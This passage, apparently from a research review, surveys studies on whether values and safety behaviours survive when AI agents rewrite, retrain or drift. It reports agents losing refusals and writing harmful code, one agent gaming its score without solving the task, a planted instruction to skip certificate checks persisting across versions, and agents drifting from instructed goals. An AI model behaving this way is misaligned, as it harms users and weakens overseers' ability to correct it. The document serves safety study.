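But this would protect a weak value only if it shared machinery with the agent's main goal. Models with emergent misalignment usually still write coherently, so the traits that change together seem to be mostly ones that people would call moral. The pi agent's main goal is arithmetic, so an error that made it callous, dishonest and reckless might leave that goal untouched, and a test of its overall performance would show little wrong. An agent that mainly wanted to be kind and had a weaker wish to be honest would be better protected.

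The links are also incomplete. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, affecting answers to some questions much more than others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, because different fine-tuning runs can produce different mixtures of them. It also separates emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without becoming generally malicious.

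### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A trivial preference can also survive a change that nobody designed to preserve it. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that one model can pass a liking for an animal to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

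A successor trained on its predecessor's output might inherit some of the predecessor's values in the same way, even if neither of them checked for those values. The pi agent's wish about humans could then pass to the next version through pages of digits. Unwanted preferences could spread this way too, including any caused by an earlier error.

This may not be dependable. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears if LoRA adds too few or too many parameters, or if the training changes all of the student's parameters. In one case, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50% when the test included the same standard introductory text that the student had seen during training, but only to about 13% without it. Other researchers have found conditions that strengthen the effect. One, according to the title of *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*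 (2026), is regularisation, a family of techniques that restrain how a model fits its training data. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), preferences also passed between models that handle both images and text, and more strongly when the student trained on more of the teacher's output.

The preferences in these experiments were trivial, but they were not weak in the teacher. The researchers had told it, for example, that it thought about cats all the time. A weak preference would presumably leave a much fainter trace in an agent's output. Complicated preferences also seem harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method clearly transferred a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to transfer the idea that "AI is superior to humans". A wish for humans to do well is at least as complicated as that idea.

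## What do AI agents lose when they rewrite themselves?

Many AI agents that rewrite themselves change only the software around their language model, such as their code, written instructions, stored memories or the steps they follow in a task. Some also retrain the model on examples it has produced. The agents or their developers usually judge these changes by how well the agent then does its job, but a few researchers have also measured other behavior, such as refusals of harmful requests.

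### Agents that rewrite their code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests on programming tasks. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

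After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repair jobs from open-source software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the rewrites that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score. When the system had no archive and always rewrote its latest version, it improved less, because one bad rewrite made the following ones harder.

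Programming abilities outside the acceptance test did not decay. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. Both tests involve finding, reading and editing files. A better editing tool therefore helps with both, but it would not help preserve a value unrelated to editing code.

Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes and found nothing harmful, but their benchmarks measured only coding. They warned that if a benchmark leaves out something people want, such as safety, repeated rewrites could make the problem worse. In a separate trial aimed at reducing false statements, one agent raised its score without solving the problem.

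The archive would partly protect a weak value, because it keeps old versions that still have it. But the system chooses parents by their coding scores and number of offspring, so a version that had lost the value would be just as likely to have descendants as one that still had it.

An unwanted change can also outlast its cause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite the part of itself that makes the rewrites. They planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects because no outside authority has verified them. The system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. Perhaps removing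 the instruction didn't improve the score on those tasks. This was a deliberate attack, but an accidental change that didn't affect the score could last for the same reason.

### Refusals after self-improvement

The clearest evidence of decay comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. In two of their experiments, they asked agents for harmful code after the agents had improved at programming.

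| What the agent changed | Rounds | Refusals before | Refusals after | After an attempted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory of past work | 3 | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its working procedure | 20 | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the first experiment, the agent summarised strategies from its earlier programming work and could see these notes when it received the harmful requests. It fulfilled 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. In another quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The repair was to instruct the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently.

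In the second, the agent used a new, seemingly harmless procedure of making three separate attempts at each task and then choosing among them. But it could choose a more detailed answer over a safer one. In one case it chose working code for contacting an attacker's server over a version that only simulated the contact by printing a message. Telling it to pay attention to safety helped slightly.

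Shao and colleagues also tested models that had retrained themselves, some by inventing programming problems and learning from their attempts to solve them. Every model became less safe. When they measured two models every ten steps over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually, even though the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

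A simulated customer-service agent changed much more abruptly. It behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then began giving unsafe answers by round 60. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. The agent was tested on ten questions every ten rounds, so the results show roughly when it changed but provide little evidence of how often such changes occur.

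The pi agent had the same chance of losing a value at every rewrite, and any loss was complete. The customer-service agent's change resembles a complete loss, but the retrained models lost their safety gradually. An audit that checks for missing values could overlook a gradual decline until most of the value was gone.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without removing what its model learned. In related tests, Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of past interactions in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. Several models then chose that action in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe, so deleting the records would probably have restored the earlier behaviour.

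An agent can become more or less safe depending on what it stores in memory. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Zhao and colleagues found that an agent became more inclined to take unsafe actions after storing experiences of carrying out harmless tasks. Storing experiences of refusal made it safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

The size of the problem also depends on which cases researchers count. *SEABench* (2026) reports safety failures in 316 of 720 tests of agents that had changed themselves and in none of 720 matching tests of unchanged agents. These tests came from a procedure designed to find situations where self-improvement leads to failures. Across all the situations the researchers generated, the changed agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged agents in 833 (24%). The second comparison is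 probably a better guide to the typical effect, although these situations were still meant to be difficult.

These experiments show that a property can decay when the acceptance test ignores it. They are weaker evidence that weak values disappear first. The agent that initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests saw its refusal rate fall by almost half in three rounds. All the agents that lost their refusals had tests that gave refusals no weight, however strongly the original model had tended to refuse.

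### Agents that rewrite their instructions

Instructions are easier to track across versions because anyone can read them. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models the tools to write and revise their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked, and ran each model three times with each of these instructions, for 54 runs in total.

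The same stated values, mainly honesty, clarity and curiosity, kept appearing in the prompts of all six models. They remained even in a run that Stroganov extended to 101 versions, in which GPT-4o typically replaced about 30% of the prompt's distinct words at each step. Other content did disappear. When GPT-4o tried to make itself happier, its prompts had stopped describing it as an AI by the tenth version.

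This is weak evidence that the models' values are durable, because only the prompt changed. The same trained model wrote every version and would probably have restored its usual values to any prompt that had lost them. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, which may not match how the models behaved. In a blind comparison of answers produced under successive GPT-4o prompts, a judge had no reliable preference in any of 20 cases. If the wording of the prompt hardly affects the model's answers, losing a value from the prompt may not matter much.

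The models rarely checked whether an earlier improvement had survived. Across 1,764 test conversations in the runs where they tried to improve themselves, Stroganov found only 44 questions that a model had repeated after a later rewrite, 37 of them from Grok-4. This count covers only exact repeats, so it may miss reworded ones. GPT-5.1 seems to have made itself worse without detecting the decline. In 18 comparisons, the judge preferred the older version's answer eight times and the newer version's three times.

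Their tests also concentrated on ordinary requests, which made up 78% of GPT-4o's test conversations. Morally difficult situations made up 4% and emergencies 0%. Yet GPT-4o justified its hundredth version partly by saying it had added comprehensive frameworks for handling crises. If a rewrite had damaged its behaviour in a crisis, its own tests would have been very unlikely to show it.

Some models limited the danger by making fewer changes. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 72% of its drafts and stopped within ten rewrites in every run, usually within three. GPT-4o rejected under 4% of its drafts and stopped by itself in only one of nine runs.

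Another experiment suggests that stated values can lose some of their effect when an agent can edit them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of what to value and restored the original wording before each of 15 rounds. Across six tasks, agents told to prefer bold changes scored higher on average than agents told to value caution and stability. When the agents could revise the statements, scores fell for the values that had performed best and rose for those that had performed worst, so the differences narrowed. This would happen if the revisions made the statements more alike, but the scores are only indirect evidence that they did.

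### Measuring drift from the original

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared each new version with the original to catch gradual changes. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, worked on 189 programming, maths and factual tasks for up to 20 cycles. After each cycle, the system turned an evaluation of the model's answer into a new prompt for the next attempt.

They measured drift with an index that combines four differences between the original and current answers:

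drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

"Distribution" is how far the overall pattern of recent answers has moved, and "structure" covers features such as length and the use of lists. The weights were chosen because they best matched human judgements of drift in a small trial. Average drift rose in the first few cycles, then levelled off below the limit of 0.44, at about 0.35 for programming and maths and just under 0.4 for factual questions.

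The system also checked whether answers obeyed specific rules. It found no violations in programming and maths, but 170 in the 63 factual tasks, including 91 invented claims and 48 cases of overconfidence. Quality improved by 18% in programming and 17% in maths, but by only 4% in the factual tasks.

The rules that survived were mostly easy to check, such as the rule that a program must be valid Python, while those that failed required a judgement about truth or confidence. This fits the prediction that values that are hard to check are more exposed to error, whatever their weight. The system even emphasised ethical violations more than formatting mistakes when it wrote the next prompt, but Sahoo and colleagues did not test what difference this made.

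The low drift figures are less reassuring than they look. The system stopped working on a task if drift passed the limit, which helped keep the averages below it. The experiment also had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it can't show how much drift they prevented. The paper is inconsistent in places too, giving the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

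An index of this kind would also be poor at detecting the loss of a weak value. Removing the pi agent's wish about humans would leave the index unchanged for most answers, while turning an answer into a list could raise it noticeably.

### Undoing a change

Restoring an earlier version helps only if it restores everything that the change affected. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether an agent returns to its old behaviour when someone restores its written description of itself. The original description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for short, decisive answers, and had the agent build up memories from conversations with users who wanted such answers. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

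Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the new one. After the restoration it was 5.4, so the share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two thirds of the change had survived, even though the description was back to normal.

The experiment used one family of models and five test questions, and Tallam calls it preliminary. The agent's memories recorded users asking for fast, confident answers, but the experiment didn't include an agent that had those memories and had never had the edited description. Such an agent might have become just as decisive. If so, the result would show that memory influences behaviour, but not that the edit had a lasting effect.

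An agent's memories could help or harm a weak value. If a rewrite deleted the pi agent's wish to treat humans well but left its older memories alone, those memories might keep it doing so for a while. If the agent then restored the wish from an archive, memories formed while the wish was missing might still lead it to ignore humans.

### Strong and weak values under pressure

A value can also lose influence when an agent does not rewrite itself. Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. All the agents they tested tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. They found evidence that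 the drift came partly from the agents' growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing strong values with weak ones in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They tested three pairs of competing values: usefulness of data and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. They instructed an agent to follow one value in a pair, while comments in the code it was editing urged it to follow the other. They then swapped the two values. Each of three models did 12 tasks in a row, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times.

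GPT-5 mini drifted most. When its instructions favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it obeyed its instructions at first but was breaking them in every run by the ninth task. When the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, it drifted little from security. Both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up usefulness for privacy, but almost never the reverse. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy under pressure.

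Saebo and colleagues found that models drift towards the values they hold more strongly, but this does not establish that strong values last longer than weak ones. They had no separate measure of how strongly a model held each value and inferred its preferences from the direction in which it drifted, so the finding is partly true by definition. The pressure on the models was also deliberate persuasion, unlike an accidental error in a rewrite. And the values were all closely related to safety, which developers train models on heavily.

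The results show that a model's trained preferences can override an explicit instruction, though this can take several tasks to appear. GPT-5 mini would have looked fully obedient in a check after the first task. Similarly, a weak value might still guide an agent's behaviour in a short test after a rewrite, even though a stronger one will override it later.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given agents the same preference at several strengths and then tracked how long each lasted as the agents rewrote themselves. The experiments on refusals did not measure how much the agents valued refusing. Stroganov let each model choose its own values, and Liang and colleagues varied which values an agent had but not how strongly it held them.

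Most published series of rewrites are also short. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey published in October 2026, lists the lengths of several leading self-improvement experiments. One agent edited itself 15 times, another study followed agents for 20 or 40 rounds of experience, and a third ran for two cycles of retraining. Hyperagents ran for 100 rounds of search, but a round of search, a round of experience and a cycle of retraining involve very different amounts of change. The survey concludes that whether behavioural constraints last through repeated revisions of the rewriting process "remains a longitudinal research problem".

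A short series of rewrites will probably miss slow losses. If each rewrite has a 10% chance of destroying a value, there is a 79% chance of seeing the loss within 15 rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance, as it did for the pi agent's preference for tidy records, the chance of seeing the loss falls to 14%. An experiment on weak values would need many more rewrites or many parallel runs.

The experiment would also need a way to vary a preference's strength without changing how hard the preference is to check. Researchers could, for example, give agents a points system in which the same minor goal is worth a tenth of the total in some runs and a thousandth in others. The agents would have to use a fixed computing budget for their checks, so that they had a reason to ration them. If the minor goal disappeared sooner when it was worth less, the researchers could see whether the agents had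 checked it less or the loss had been too small to show in their overall score.
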